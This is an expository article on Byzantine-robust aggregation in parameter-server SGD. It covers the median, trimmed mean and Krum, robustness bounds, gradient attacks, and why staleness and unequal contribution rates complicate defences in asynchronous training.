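# Byzantine-robust aggregation in asynchronous training and the role of bounded delays

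## Parameter-server training and robust aggregation in synchronous rounds

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results, through a fault or on purpose. Most of these methods compare the computers' results and limit the influence of outliers. They were first developed for synchronous training, where the computers work in rounds and every round ends with a full set of results. Asynchronous training has no rounds, and each result changes the model as soon as it arrives. Since 2018, researchers have also developed defences for asynchronous training, most of which rely on a bound on either how late an honest result may be or how often a single computer may contribute.

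A model is a vector w of d parameters. Training adjusts w to reduce the loss F(w), the model's average error on the data. The gradient ∇F(w) points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it from one random example or a small batch, which gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average.

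To spread this work over several machines, engineers commonly use a parameter server ("the server"), a central machine that holds the model and updates it using the gradients it receives. The other m machines, called workers, compute gradients on their shares of the data and communicate only with the server.

### Synchronous and asynchronous steps

In a synchronous round the server sends its current model w^t to all the workers. Each worker k computes a gradient g_k on that model and sends it back. The server waits for all m gradients and then makes one step:

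w^(t+1) = w^t − η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_m) / m

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The index t counts the server's steps, and the whole system measures time in these steps. The system uses extra machines because averaging m independent estimates divides their variance by m.

In each synchronous round, the server must wait for the slowest worker, and workers' speeds differ a good deal in practice. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists unequal hardware, network latency, faulty devices and stragglers in GPU clusters. Some systems can hardly run synchronous rounds at all. In federated learning, where training data stay on their owners' devices, many devices are offline at any given moment, and *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2023) calls synchronous methods impractical for such cases.

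In asynchronous training no worker waits for another. In the plain form, the server makes a step on every arriving gradient and at once sends the new model back to the worker that delivered it:

w^(t+1) = w^t − η · ∇f(w^(t−τ); z)

Here z is the example that the worker drew, f is the loss on that example, and τ is the delay: the number of server steps between sending a model to a worker and receiving the gradient computed on it. A gradient with a delay above zero is stale, because it belongs to an older model than the one it changes. In synchronous training the server makes no step while it waits, so every delay is zero. (Otsuka and colleagues number the steps differently, and a gradient on the current model has a delay of 1 in their notation.)

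Suppose two workers need one second per gradient and a third needs ten. Synchronous training completes one step in ten seconds, using all three gradients. In asynchronous training, the two fast workers deliver twenty gradients in that time, so the slow worker's first gradient arrives with a delay of 20. With four fast workers, the delay would be 40, even though the slow worker's speed is unchanged. Delay is measured in steps rather than seconds, so it depends on the speed of the other workers.

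The harm a stale gradient does depends on how far the model has moved since the worker received it. Take the loss F(w) = w²/2, whose gradient is w and whose minimum is at 0. The server sends w = 2 to a slow worker, which will return the gradient 2. If the other workers have brought the model to 0.5 by then, the returned gradient has the right sign but is four times too large. If they have overshot to −0.5, it pushes the model further from the minimum. Asynchronous SGD nevertheless converges under suitable conditions. Older proofs assumed a maximum delay and gave convergence rates that worsened as it grew. Otsuka and colleagues recount that two groups independently showed in 2022 that the rate need not depend on the maximum delay. These results assume that all workers follow the protocol.

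### From Byzantine generals to Byzantine workers

Workers that do not follow the protocol are called Byzantine, after the 1982 paper "The Byzantine Generals Problem" by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In the paper's story, several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who may send any message to anyone, and the loyal generals must still agree on a common plan. The story stands for a computer system in which a broken part may do anything, which is much harder to handle than a part that simply stops.

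Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, were among the first to apply this failure model to SGD. They explain why it is a poor fit for the classical remedy of replication, in which all machines carry out the same operations and agree on the outcome. If the workers agree on a sample of data and each computes the same update from it, every worker does all the work and nothing is gained by having many. If they agree only on an update that one of them proposes, they cannot tell whether the proposer computed it from real data. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, point out that SGD needs no consensus on exact values and tolerates some noise. Defences at the time therefore guaranteed only a bounded distance between the aggregated gradient and the true one, which Xie and colleagues argue is not enough because the direction of the step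 also matters.

An honest worker, then, is one that follows the protocol, at whatever speed. A Byzantine worker is one whose gradient may be any vector at all. The cause may be innocent, such as a flipped bit in memory or a stalled process, but the theory allows for the worst: Byzantine workers know the server's rule and the gradients of all the others, and they can act together. Their number is f, and δ = f/m is their share. The server itself is reliable by assumption. (For asynchronous training Yang and Li also speak of loyal workers, which finish their tasks without any fault and whose gradients reach the server correctly, and separately of heavily delayed workers, whose delay exceeds a fixed maximum.)

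### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A single Byzantine worker can control an average. Suppose a model has one parameter and four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. A fifth worker can make the mean −3.2 by sending 5 × (−3.2) − 4.0 = −20. The server then steps in the wrong direction, 3.2 times as far as it should have stepped in the right one. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, whatever non-zero weights the server gives to the workers, one Byzantine worker can force any result by cancelling the others' contributions and adding its own target.

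Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a function that stays near the honest average even when some inputs are arbitrary. Two of the simplest treat each coordinate of the gradient separately, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the m values received for a coordinate and keeps the middle one. The five values in the example are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the Byzantine worker had sent −20 million. As long as fewer than half of the values are Byzantine, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. The resulting vector may not match any that a worker sent. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1) is (2, 2).

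To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server removes a fixed share of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, then averages the rest. The share must be at least δ, so here the server removes one value from each end. Removing −20 and 1.1 leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, whose mean is about 0.97. The small error comes from removing the honest 1.1, since the server has to trim both ends because a Byzantine value could be at either.

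Yin and colleagues also showed that if every worker holds N data points, then for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) no method can bring the error below the order of δ/√N + 1/√(Nm). The term 1/√(Nm) is the ordinary statistical error of a dataset with Nm points. The term δ/√N is due to the Byzantine workers, and adding workers does not shrink it if the proportion of Byzantine workers stays the same. The trimmed mean attains this rate. The median has an additional error term of order 1/N, which does not matter when each worker holds at least about as many data points as there are workers.

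Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, treats each gradient as a whole and selects one of them. An obvious alternative, selecting the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, works against one Byzantine worker but fails against two. Suppose five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, one Byzantine worker sends −20, and a second sends −2.5, which is the mean of all seven numbers. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server selects −2.5. The server would never select −20 itself, but that value moves the mean away from the honest gradients to the value the second Byzantine worker sends.

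Krum therefore ignores distant gradients when it computes the scores:

1. For each gradient, find the m − f − 2 other gradients closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours. The sum is the gradient's score.
3. Use the gradient with the lowest score as the update, and discard the others.

With seven workers and f = 2, Krum scores each gradient against its three nearest neighbours. The accomplice's −2.5 now scores 36.06 because its nearest neighbours are honest gradients far from it, while each honest 1.0 scores 0.01, and the server picks one of these. In the smaller example, with five workers and f = 1, Krum uses two neighbours. Both gradients of 1.0 score 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −20 scores about 878, so Krum returns 1.0.

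The server can still select a Byzantine gradient, but only a harmless one, because its score must be no higher than that of any honest gradient. Each honest gradient has f + 1 gradients outside its neighbourhood, and since only f workers are Byzantine, at least one of those gradients is honest. Every neighbour is therefore no further away than some honest gradient. This means that distances between honest gradients bound the honest scores, and therefore the score of the selected gradient. The proof requires 2f + 2 < m. It also requires the noise in the honest gradients to be small compared with the length of the true gradient, which becomes harder to satisfy as training approaches a minimum and the true gradient shrinks. The server compares every pair of gradients, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of workers.

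### How close the result must come to the honest average

These rules arrived with different guarantees under different assumptions, which made them hard to compare. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed a common yardstick, which with small changes has become the usual one. Suppose that at least (1 − δ)m of the gradients are honest, with δ below one half, and that any two honest gradients g_i and g_j satisfy

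E‖g_i − g_j‖² ≤ ρ²

so that ρ measures how widely the honest gradients scatter. An aggregation rule is (δ, c)-robust if its output ĝ satisfies

E‖ĝ − ḡ‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

where ḡ is the average of the honest gradients and c is a constant. With no Byzantine workers the rule has to return the exact average. It must also do so when all the honest gradients coincide, since they are then a majority of identical vectors and easy to recognise. Between these extremes some error is unavoidable. Karimireddy and colleagues adapt a known lower bound from robust statistics, by which no rule can get below the order of δρ², however many workers there are. Above one half the error can be infinite.

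In the five-worker example, δ is 0.2 and the mean squared difference between two honest gradients is about 0.013, so δρ² is roughly 0.0027. The squared error of the trimmed mean is 0.0011, well below that, while the squared error of the plain mean is 4.2², or 17.6. These figures come from a single draw, so they give an idea of the scale but cannot establish a property that concerns expectations.

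The median and Krum do not meet the condition without modification. Suppose an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum can return only +1 or −1, even with thousands of workers and no attackers. Such rules select a value near the middle of the gradients, which differs from the mean when the honest gradients form several clusters or have a long tail on one side. Karimireddy and colleagues produced this failure without Byzantine workers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by making each digit half as frequent as the one before. Rules based on the median and the geometric median stopped at about 75% accuracy, the share of the two most frequent digits, because the gradients for the other eight looked like outliers. The trimmed mean was not limited to this accuracy.

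Robust aggregation becomes harder when workers hold different kinds of data. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) let 5 of 25 workers copy the gradients of one honest worker, which gave that worker too much weight without introducing any false gradients. Accuracy on MNIST fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, but stayed at about 93% with undefended averaging. They propose shuffling the gradients, averaging them in small groups of s, and applying the robust rule to the group averages. This reduces the variance by a factor of s, but one Byzantine gradient corrupts its whole group's average. With this method, Krum satisfies the condition for δ below one quarter and the median for δ below one half, though the bound for the median grows with the number of parameters.

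*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar ranking with a stricter definition that involves no probabilities. The squared distance between the rule's output and the average of any m − f of the vectors must be at most κ times the variance of those m − f vectors. No rule can achieve a κ below f/(m − 2f), which is about 0.01 for one Byzantine worker among a hundred. In that case, the proven coefficient is about 0.06 for the trimmed mean but about 6 for a slightly modified Krum, because Krum's coefficient does not fall towards zero when Byzantine workers become rare. The median has the same weakness. Claims that Krum or the median is robust in the sense of cδρ² therefore usually rely on an unstated assumption that a mixing step comes first.

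### Attacks inside the spread of honest gradients

A value of −20 among values near 1 is easy to deal with, but a competent attacker sends gradients so close to the honest ones that there are no grounds for excluding them. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which the Byzantine workers shift every coordinate by a modest multiple of the standard deviation of the honest values. With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, a shift of 1.75 standard deviations suffices. Two honest workers will probably lie even further out, and these two and the 24 Byzantine workers form a majority, so the median falls on the false value. In the paper's experiments, corrupting 20% of the workers was enough to cut a model's accuracy on the image set CIFAR-10 by 50%, and the same false gradients defeated the trimmed mean, Krum and a combination of the two.

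*Fall of Empires* describes attacks on the direction of the step. Once the true gradient is shorter than the noise, an aggregate can be close to it and still point the opposite way, which makes closeness of little help. In an example from Xie and colleagues, honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which lies within the honest range, as the rule guarantees, but still moves the model uphill. Against Krum, the Byzantine workers instead send small multiples of the true gradient with its sign reversed. These vectors are close together and so obtain low scores.

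Both attacks do little damage in any one round and accumulate over many. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no choice of rule can cure this as long as the server looks at each round in isolation: for every such method there is a well-behaved convex problem on which an error proportional to δ and to the variance of the gradients remains for good. Their answer is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its own gradients,

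v_k ← (1 − β) · g_k + β · v_k

and the server applies its robust rule to the vectors v_k. With β = 0.9 this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. The noise of an honest worker changes from round to round and largely cancels out, to about a tenth of its variance, whereas a steady malicious shift does not cancel. In the terms of the condition above, ρ shrinks, and with it the room in which an attacker can hide. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved all the rules they tried, most clearly against these two attacks. The weakness to hidden attacks thus already exists in synchronous training and is no product of delays. The remedy does not transfer so easily, since under asynchrony a running average also accumulates stale gradients, a difficulty that Otsuka and colleagues note even for systems without any Byzantine worker.

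### Three premises

Median, trimmed mean and Krum all assume that the server has a full set of gradients. A value is an outlier only relative to other values, and m and f count gradients in that set. Yang and Li note that the server can compare gradients with each other in a synchronous round because it receives all of them in each iteration. However, a Byzantine worker may send nothing, and a server that waited for every gradient would then wait forever. Blanchard and colleagues let the server replace a missing gradient with a zero vector, which is possible only because synchronous communication has a known time by which every honest message has arrived.

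All the gradients must also be computed from the same model. The proofs treat the honest gradients as independent draws around one vector, ∇F(w^t), so the distance between two of them reflects sampling noise and, where the data differ, the difference between datasets. The bound ρ² covers only these sources of scatter. If the workers had started from different models, the differences between the models would also contribute to the distance between honest gradients, and a correctly computed gradient could lie far from the rest.

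Finally, each worker contributes exactly one vector per round. The theorems limit the number of Byzantine workers, but the rules depend on a limit on the number of Byzantine vectors, and the two limits are the same only if each worker supplies one vector. If the Byzantine worker in the example could pose as three workers, the server would hold seven values and the median would fall to 0.9. If it could pose as five, the median would be −20. Karimireddy and colleagues mention this danger but consider it manageable, because participants can register before training begins so that nobody appears under several names. Registration is sufficient in a synchronous round because the server accepts only one gradient from each registered worker, so a fast worker has no more influence than a slow one.

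## Why the comparison fails when gradients arrive one at a time

An asynchronous server holds a single gradient when it makes a step, so the robust rules of synchronous training have no other gradients to compare it with. The median of one value is that value. To protect against one Byzantine worker, the trimmed mean has to remove a value from each end, so it needs at least three values, and Krum's guarantee requires at least five gradients. If the −20 of the earlier example arrives while the honest workers are still computing, the server has no 0.9 or 1.1 to compare it with.

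When gradients arrive one at a time, the server has "nothing to compare to or aggregate", as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) observe in *Zeno++*. Ranking the gradients makes no sense either, so *Zeno++* uses a fixed threshold. Yang and Li add in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* that a server without training data of its own can hardly tell whether a single gradient is credible. The same limitation appears in *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 26 defences by whether the server works on a batch of gradients or on one, and by whether delays occur. Seventeen, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, need a batch without delays, and only seven count as fully asynchronous.

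Asynchronous SGD averages its gradients only over time. When each of five workers has delivered one gradient, the model has moved by −η(g_1 + … + g_5), which is five times the step that a synchronous server would have made with the same gradients. The server never computes the average, so there is, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, no natural averaging step to replace, for example with a median. The server could still alter each gradient before applying it, for example by shortening the long ones, and this might make the sum of the gradients robust.

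### Treating every gradient by the same fixed function

Otsuka and colleagues prove that this cannot work if the server knows nothing beyond the gradient in front of it. Let φ be any fixed function that turns one vector into another. After m arrivals the combined result is

(φ(g_1) + φ(g_2) + … + φ(g_m)) / m

With m ≥ 3 workers and a tolerated Byzantine share δ in the range 1/m ≤ δ < 1/2, no choice of φ makes this rule (δ, c)-robust for any constant c.

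The proof needs only the case in which all honest workers agree. Let m − 1 of them send the same vector v, and let one Byzantine worker send y. The honest gradients have no scatter, so ρ is 0 and the rule has to return exactly v:

((m − 1)/m) · φ(v) + (1/m) · φ(y) = v for all v and y

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so φ(y) must be the same vector for every y. But then the left-hand side is constant too, so it cannot equal v for every v.

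The result matters in practice even though honest gradients never coincide exactly, as a simple choice of φ shows. Suppose the server clips every value to the range from −2 to 2. In the five-worker example, the −20 becomes −2, and the average of −2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 is 0.4. That is far better than −3.2, and the damage is now bounded. However, the bound stays the same when the honest gradients move closer together or shrink. Near the end of training, the four honest workers may send 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. The Byzantine −2 then turns the average into −0.32, and the model moves uphill. The median of the same five values is 0.10. Under the definition of robustness, the error must fall as the honest workers agree more closely, and a fixed function cannot guarantee this.

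The server can solve this problem with side information, meaning anything it knows apart from the gradient it has just received. In centred clipping, a rule from Karimireddy and colleagues, this information is an anchor a, which is a guess at the honest average, and a radius r. The server limits each gradient's distance from the anchor to r and leaves its direction from the anchor unchanged. One gradient can then move the combined result by at most r/m, and the server can process each gradient on arrival without seeing the others. With an anchor of 0.95 and a radius of 0.2, the four honest values stay the same, the −20 becomes 0.75, and the average is 0.95, compared with an honest average of 1.0.

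The result now depends on the anchor. If the anchor were −3, the server would change every honest value to −2.8 and the −20 to −3.2, and the average would be −2.88. The proven guarantee therefore holds only if the anchor is close to the honest mean and the radius suits it. An asynchronous server has to get such an anchor from past gradients, some of which may be Byzantine, or from its own data.

### Gradients computed on different models

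Even if the server keeps back several gradients so that it can compare them, the workers computed them on different models. In *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) presented Kardam, which they describe as the first asynchronous SGD method to tolerate Byzantine workers. Their drawing of the problem shows the gradients of up-to-date honest workers clustered around the true gradient, with the gradient of a stale honest worker well outside the cluster. The stale worker's gradient is correct for the model it was computed on, but the server no longer uses that model.

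How far outside it can lie follows from a standard assumption, that the gradient changes at a limited rate. For some constant L, called the smoothness constant,

‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for any two models x and y. Let u^s be the vector that the server applied at step s, from whichever worker it came. During a delay of τ steps the model moves by

w^t − w^(t−τ) = −η · (u^(t−τ) + … + u^(t−1))

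If none of these vectors is longer than G, the distance covered is at most η · τ · G. Putting this into the smoothness condition gives the drift bound:

‖∇F(w^t) − ∇F(w^(t−τ))‖ ≤ L · η · τ · G

Even without sampling noise, the bound on the difference between the fresh true gradient and the stale one grows in proportion to the delay τ. Unless τ is limited, this bound puts no limit on how far an honest gradient may deviate.

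Differences in delay also weaken the guarantees of the robust rules. When two honest workers compute on the same model and each has noise of variance σ², the expected squared distance between their gradients is at most 2σ². If their delays differ by k steps, the drift between their models can increase this bound by as much as (L · η · k · G)². The sum replaces ρ² in the condition, so the permitted error c · δ · ρ² grows with the square of the difference in delays. The condition also measures error relative to the average of the honest gradients, and if those are stale, their average itself differs from the gradient at the current model.

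Long delays are also normal. Each server step uses one gradient and makes the m − 1 gradients still being computed one step older. Over a long run the average delay is therefore m − 1, whatever the workers' speeds, so doubling the number of workers roughly doubles the average delay. Individual delays can be much longer than the average. When Otsuka and colleagues ran 40 workers on a machine with 20 processor cores, most delays were moderate, but some were far above 40.

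### An honest gradient that looks worse than an attack

The loss is again F(w) = w²/2, with the model starting at w = 10 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is w, so each honest step multiplies w by 0.9. A slow worker receives the model at the start. By the time it returns its gradient, the server has made 15 steps with fresh gradients and w is about 2.06.

The server now compares three gradients. A fast honest worker sends 2.06, the slow one sends 10, and a Byzantine worker sends −1. The slow worker's value is 7.94 away from the fresh gradient, and the Byzantine value only 3.06. A filter that drops the value farthest from the rest removes the slow honest worker and keeps the attacker. The average of the two remaining values is 0.53, about a quarter of the correct gradient. (The drift bound, with L = 1 and G = 10, allows a difference of 15. The actual difference is smaller because the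 steps became shorter along the way.)

A more tolerant filter does not help. To admit the slow worker's gradient of 10, the server would have to accept anything within 7.94 of the fresh gradient, including values as low as −5.88. A gradient of −5.88 moves the model uphill almost three times as far as the correct gradient would move it downhill. The attacker could also send 10, exactly as the slow worker does. One such gradient does no harm here, since it moves the model from 2.06 to 1.06. Three in a row move it past the minimum to −0.94, and each additional one moves it further away. The server cannot determine from the value 10 alone whether it came from an honest straggler or from an attacker repeating an old gradient.

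The median does better than the filter on these three values because it returns 2.06. But when most values are honest, the median is guaranteed only to lie within their range, and delays have widened that range from almost nothing to the interval between 2.06 and 10.

Byzantine gradients that the server has already accepted can make honest workers' delayed gradients less accurate. The bound G is assumed only for honest gradients, so a Byzantine vector may have any length unless the server shortens it. Suppose that at the sixteenth step the server accepts a Byzantine gradient of 60, which moves the model from 2.06 to −3.94. The slow worker's gradient of 10 is now 13.94 away from the fresh one, compared with 8.15 if the sixteenth step had been honest. It also has the wrong sign. Without the attack, this honest gradient would only have been too large, but now it is harmful, and a filter would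 have good grounds for rejecting it. An attack can also reduce the drift, since a Byzantine step back towards 10 would bring the model closer to the one the slow worker used, so the length of the path gives only an upper limit on the drift.

### Curvature and the window of synchrony

In the drift bound, the constant L stands for the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope changes from place to place. If the slope were constant, L would be 0, every model would have the same gradient, and delays would be harmless. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that the curvature sets a "window of synchrony" within which a synchronous method still works under asynchrony. The window is narrower when the loss is more curved around the current model.

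The example shows this if we replace the loss with the flatter w²/20, whose gradient is w/10, and keep the learning rate at 0.1. After 15 steps the model has moved only from 10 to 8.60. The fresh gradient is 0.86, the stale one is 1.00, and a Byzantine −1 is now clearly the outlier. If the server tolerates a drift of one tenth of G, the bound allows a delay of one step on the first loss and ten on the second. But part of this gain comes from slow progress. An engineer who saw that the loss was flat would raise the learning rate. At a rate of 1, the model would again reach 2.06 after 15 steps, and the stale gradient would be nearly five times as large as the fresh one. The allowable delay depends on the product of L and η, so a smaller learning rate allows longer delays but slows training.

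To use the window, a server would need to know the curvature, which takes a lot of computation to measure. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, describes the curvature fully but has d² entries for a model with d parameters. The small image classifier in the experiments of Otsuka and colleagues has 66,230 parameters, so its Hessian would have about 4.4 billion entries. Damaskinos and colleagues add that the server would have to collect a quorum of gradients to estimate the curvature, and would lose the main advantage of asynchrony, the ability to update the model as soon as one gradient arrives.

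Kardam therefore substitutes a single number, the change in a worker's gradient divided by the change in the model. The server rejects a gradient if this number is unusually high compared with the other workers' values. According to the paper that introduced Kardam, the filter will also reject honest workers, namely fast ones that reach a curved region before the others and slow ones that are still in a curved region after the others have left. In a test with ten honest workers and the filter set for three attackers, it discarded 27.9% or 19.6% of the gradients, depending on how strongly the server reduced the weight of stale ones. By design, the share of workers it flags roughly matches the share assumed to be Byzantine.

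### Workers with unequal numbers of gradients

Asynchrony also removes the rule of one gradient per worker. In the earlier example with two fast workers and a slow one, the server receives 21 gradients in ten seconds, ten from each fast worker and one from the slow one. The slow worker is one of three but supplies less than 5% of the gradients. Even without an attack, the model will hardly reflect the slow worker's data if they differ from the others'.

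If one of the fast workers is Byzantine, it supplies 10 of the 21 gradients, close to half. In general, if f Byzantine workers each send r times as many gradients as an honest one, their share of the gradients is

f · r / (f · r + m − f)

which reaches one half at r = (m − f)/f. One Byzantine worker among five needs to be four times as fast as the others, and one among a hundred 99 times as fast. Neither is out of reach, because a Byzantine worker need not compute anything and can send a made-up vector the moment it receives a new model. A bound on f then tells the server little about the set of gradients it holds. Xie and colleagues go so far as to call such a bound meaningless in fully asynchronous training, since any number of successive gradients may come from the same Byzantine worker. Taken to the extreme this is flooding, and Damaskinos and colleagues proved that no method can withstand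 it if both the delays and the number of successive gradients from one worker are unlimited.

Each accepted Byzantine gradient also advances the server by one step, so an attacker who sends gradients more often can increase the delays of honest workers without interfering with their machines or connections. Longer delays cause more drift, which makes more honest gradients look like outliers.

Registering workers gives less protection in asynchronous training than in a synchronous round, where it is sufficient. Xie and colleagues point out that a Byzantine worker may send gradients under another worker's number. An asynchronous server cannot reject a gradient just because its number has appeared before, since each worker reports many times. Signed messages would stop the impersonation, but a registered worker could still send too often in its own name.

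### The price of the obvious repairs

If the server waits for every worker, it can again compare a full set of gradients computed on the same model, one from each worker, but training is no longer asynchronous. The slowest worker sets the pace, and a worker that is offline stops the training. Blanchard and colleagues replace a missing gradient with a zero vector, but the server needs a deadline to decide that a gradient is missing. An asynchronous system has no deadline, so the server cannot tell a slow worker from one that will never answer. If it sets a deadline anyway, it treats honest stragglers as faulty. If three of five workers are late and the other two send 1.0, the median of 1.0, 1.0, 0, 0 and 0 is 0, so the model does not change even though no worker is malicious.

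The server could wait for only m − f gradients, since the f Byzantine workers may stay silent. But the missing workers may be honest and slow, and all f Byzantine workers may be among those that answered. With ten workers, four of them Byzantine, the server would wait for six gradients, of which only two might be honest. Guaranteeing an honest majority requires m > 3f, so the tolerable share of Byzantine workers falls from just under a half to just under a third. The server also discards the slow workers' gradients, which Gao and colleagues warn can lower the model's accuracy and waste the computation already done.

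Storing gradients in buffers gives the server a set to compare without making the workers wait. But the server no longer updates the model as soon as each gradient arrives, and the gradients in the set were still computed on different versions of the model. A set of the last few arrivals also may not represent the workers equally, because one fast worker could have sent all of them, so the server needs a rule for which worker's gradients go in which buffer. Yang and Li call their buffered method asynchronous for the workers and semi-asynchronous for the server. Gao and colleagues, however, list it with the methods that work on single gradients, and reserve "semi-asynchronous" for two others in which the server waits for a batch of delayed updates.

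A newer idea is to reconstruct the missing gradients. In the method of Gao and colleagues, the server first checks an arriving gradient against the same worker's previous one. It computes

λ = ‖g_new − g_old‖ / ‖w_new − w_old‖

where w_new and w_old are the models on which the worker computed the two gradients, and it discards the gradient if λ does not fit the recorded values. Staleness matters much less to this test than to a comparison between workers, because both models are the ones the worker actually used. For the loss w²/2 an honest worker's λ is 1 at any delay, as long as there is no sampling noise. With noise the test becomes unreliable when the two models are close together. A noise difference of 0.1 between gradients from models only 0.01 apart adds up to 10 to λ.

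The server then estimates from past gradients what the absent workers would have sent, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the received and estimated gradients. It therefore has one gradient per worker after a single arrival, but with 25 workers, 24 of those gradients are estimates. Each estimate can be only as accurate as the worker's past gradients allow, and these are few and old for a slow worker and may be false for a Byzantine one. Gao and colleagues report that the method withstood ten kinds of attack on five datasets, as well as an attack designed against it.

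Keeping reference data on the server solves the single-gradient problem most directly. The server computes a gradient on its own examples and checks whether the arriving one agrees with it, so it needs neither a majority nor a limit on the number of Byzantine workers. Yang and Li object that storing examples on the server raises the risk of privacy leaks and may cause legal trouble in federated learning. The examples must also resemble those of the workers, and Gao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a server has such a dataset. To limit the extra computation, Xie and colleagues let the server refresh its own gradient only occasionally, so this gradient becomes stale too. Their convergence proof sets a maximum delay for the server's gradient but not for the workers' gradients.

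## How a maximum delay separates loyal from Byzantine workers

The drift bound limits how far an honest gradient can stray only if the delay τ has a maximum. The first version of *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, March 2020) includes this maximum in its definition of a loyal worker, so an honest worker that exceeds it does not count as loyal. A theorem could instead assume that no honest worker exceeds the maximum, but on real networks one usually does.

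### The definition of March 2020

The definition applies to one server step t at a time, and only to the workers from which the server receives a gradient during that step. Let R^t be the set of these workers. If the server last sent worker k the model at step t′, the worker's delay is t − t′. The worker is loyal at step t if its gradient is correct and its delay is at most the maximum delay τ_max, so the loyal workers form the set

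L^t = { k ∈ R^t : g_k^t = ∇f(w^(t′); z) and t − t′ ≤ τ_max }

Here g_k^t is the vector that reaches the server, and z is an example the worker drew at random from its own data. Every other worker in R^t is Byzantine at step t, and its vector may have any value.

An honest worker therefore counts as Byzantine if its delay exceeds the maximum. Yang and Li remark that they need no separate assumption of bounded delay, because the definition already bounds the delay of loyal workers. They do assume that the number of Byzantine workers at each step never exceeds a constant r.

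The proof remains valid when stragglers are classed as Byzantine, because a theorem about Byzantine workers has to hold for any vector they might send, including a correct but very old gradient. The only drawback is that the classification is more pessimistic than it needs to be, since a gradient with a delay of τ_max + 1 is hardly worse than one with a delay of τ_max.

Suppose the server receives four gradients at step 10. Several gradients can belong to one step only if the server stores them first, as Yang and Li's server does in buffers. The loss is again w²/2. The model started at w = 10, and each step so far has multiplied w by 0.9, so w^10 is 3.49. Worker D computes a correct gradient and then reverses its sign.

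| Worker | Model used | Delay | Vector sent | τ_max = 0 | τ_max = 2 | τ_max = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | w^10 | 0 | 3.49 | loyal | loyal | loyal |
| B | w^8 | 2 | 4.30 | Byzantine | loyal | loyal |
| C | w^3 | 7 | 7.29 | Byzantine | Byzantine | loyal |
| D | w^10 | 0 | −3.49 | Byzantine | Byzantine | Byzantine |

The server holds the same four values in every case, but the number of Byzantine workers falls from three to two to one as τ_max rises. The median of four values can tolerate only one arbitrary value, so its guarantee covers this step only when τ_max = 7. The median is 3.90 for every τ_max here, which is a usable estimate of the fresh gradient of 3.49 even when the guarantee doesn't apply.

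A worker's status can also change from one step to the next. After delivering its gradient, C receives the current model w^10. If it returns its next gradient at step 12, its delay is 2, and with τ_max = 2 it is now loyal. C may not have become faster, since its delay also falls when the other workers slow down. "Byzantine" in this sense describes a worker's contribution to one step. The theorem limits the number of Byzantine contributions in each step but doesn't require them to always come from the same machines.

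### Synchronous training as the case of zero delay

With τ_max = 0, a loyal worker must have t′ = t, and its gradient is

g_k^t = ∇f(w^t; z)

This matches the synchronous definition, which requires an honest worker to send a correct gradient computed on the current model. Yang and Li also rely on this connection to the synchronous case in the 2023 journal version. One of their conditions for an aggregation rule applies only to training without delays, and others had already proved that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean meet it. Yang and Li's theorems then extend the result to positive delays.

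Setting the maximum delay to zero ensures that all the gradients used in a step are computed on the same model, but R^t may still contain anywhere from one worker to all of them. If A and D are the only workers to report at step 10, the server receives 3.49 and −3.49, both with a delay of zero, and no rule can identify the false one. In a synchronous round, the server would also have the other workers' gradients.

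Research on distributed optimisation without Byzantine machines commonly uses two constants for this reason. *Delay-agnostic Asynchronous Distributed Optimization*, a 2023 paper on networks of cooperating nodes, uses one constant to limit how many steps a node may go without an update and another to limit how old its information may be. Training is synchronous only if both are zero. The maximum delay τ_max corresponds only to the second constant.

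Nodes can also keep common rounds without waiting for every node's message. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020) assumes no bound on delays or on the relative speeds of the nodes, which train together without a central server. Each honest node labels its messages with the round number and waits for a quorum of messages from the current round. The quorum is no larger than the number of honest nodes, so every round eventually ends. Nodes can recognize old messages by their round number, so they don't need a maximum delay. However, a quorum can include messages from Byzantine nodes while messages from honest nodes are still in transit.

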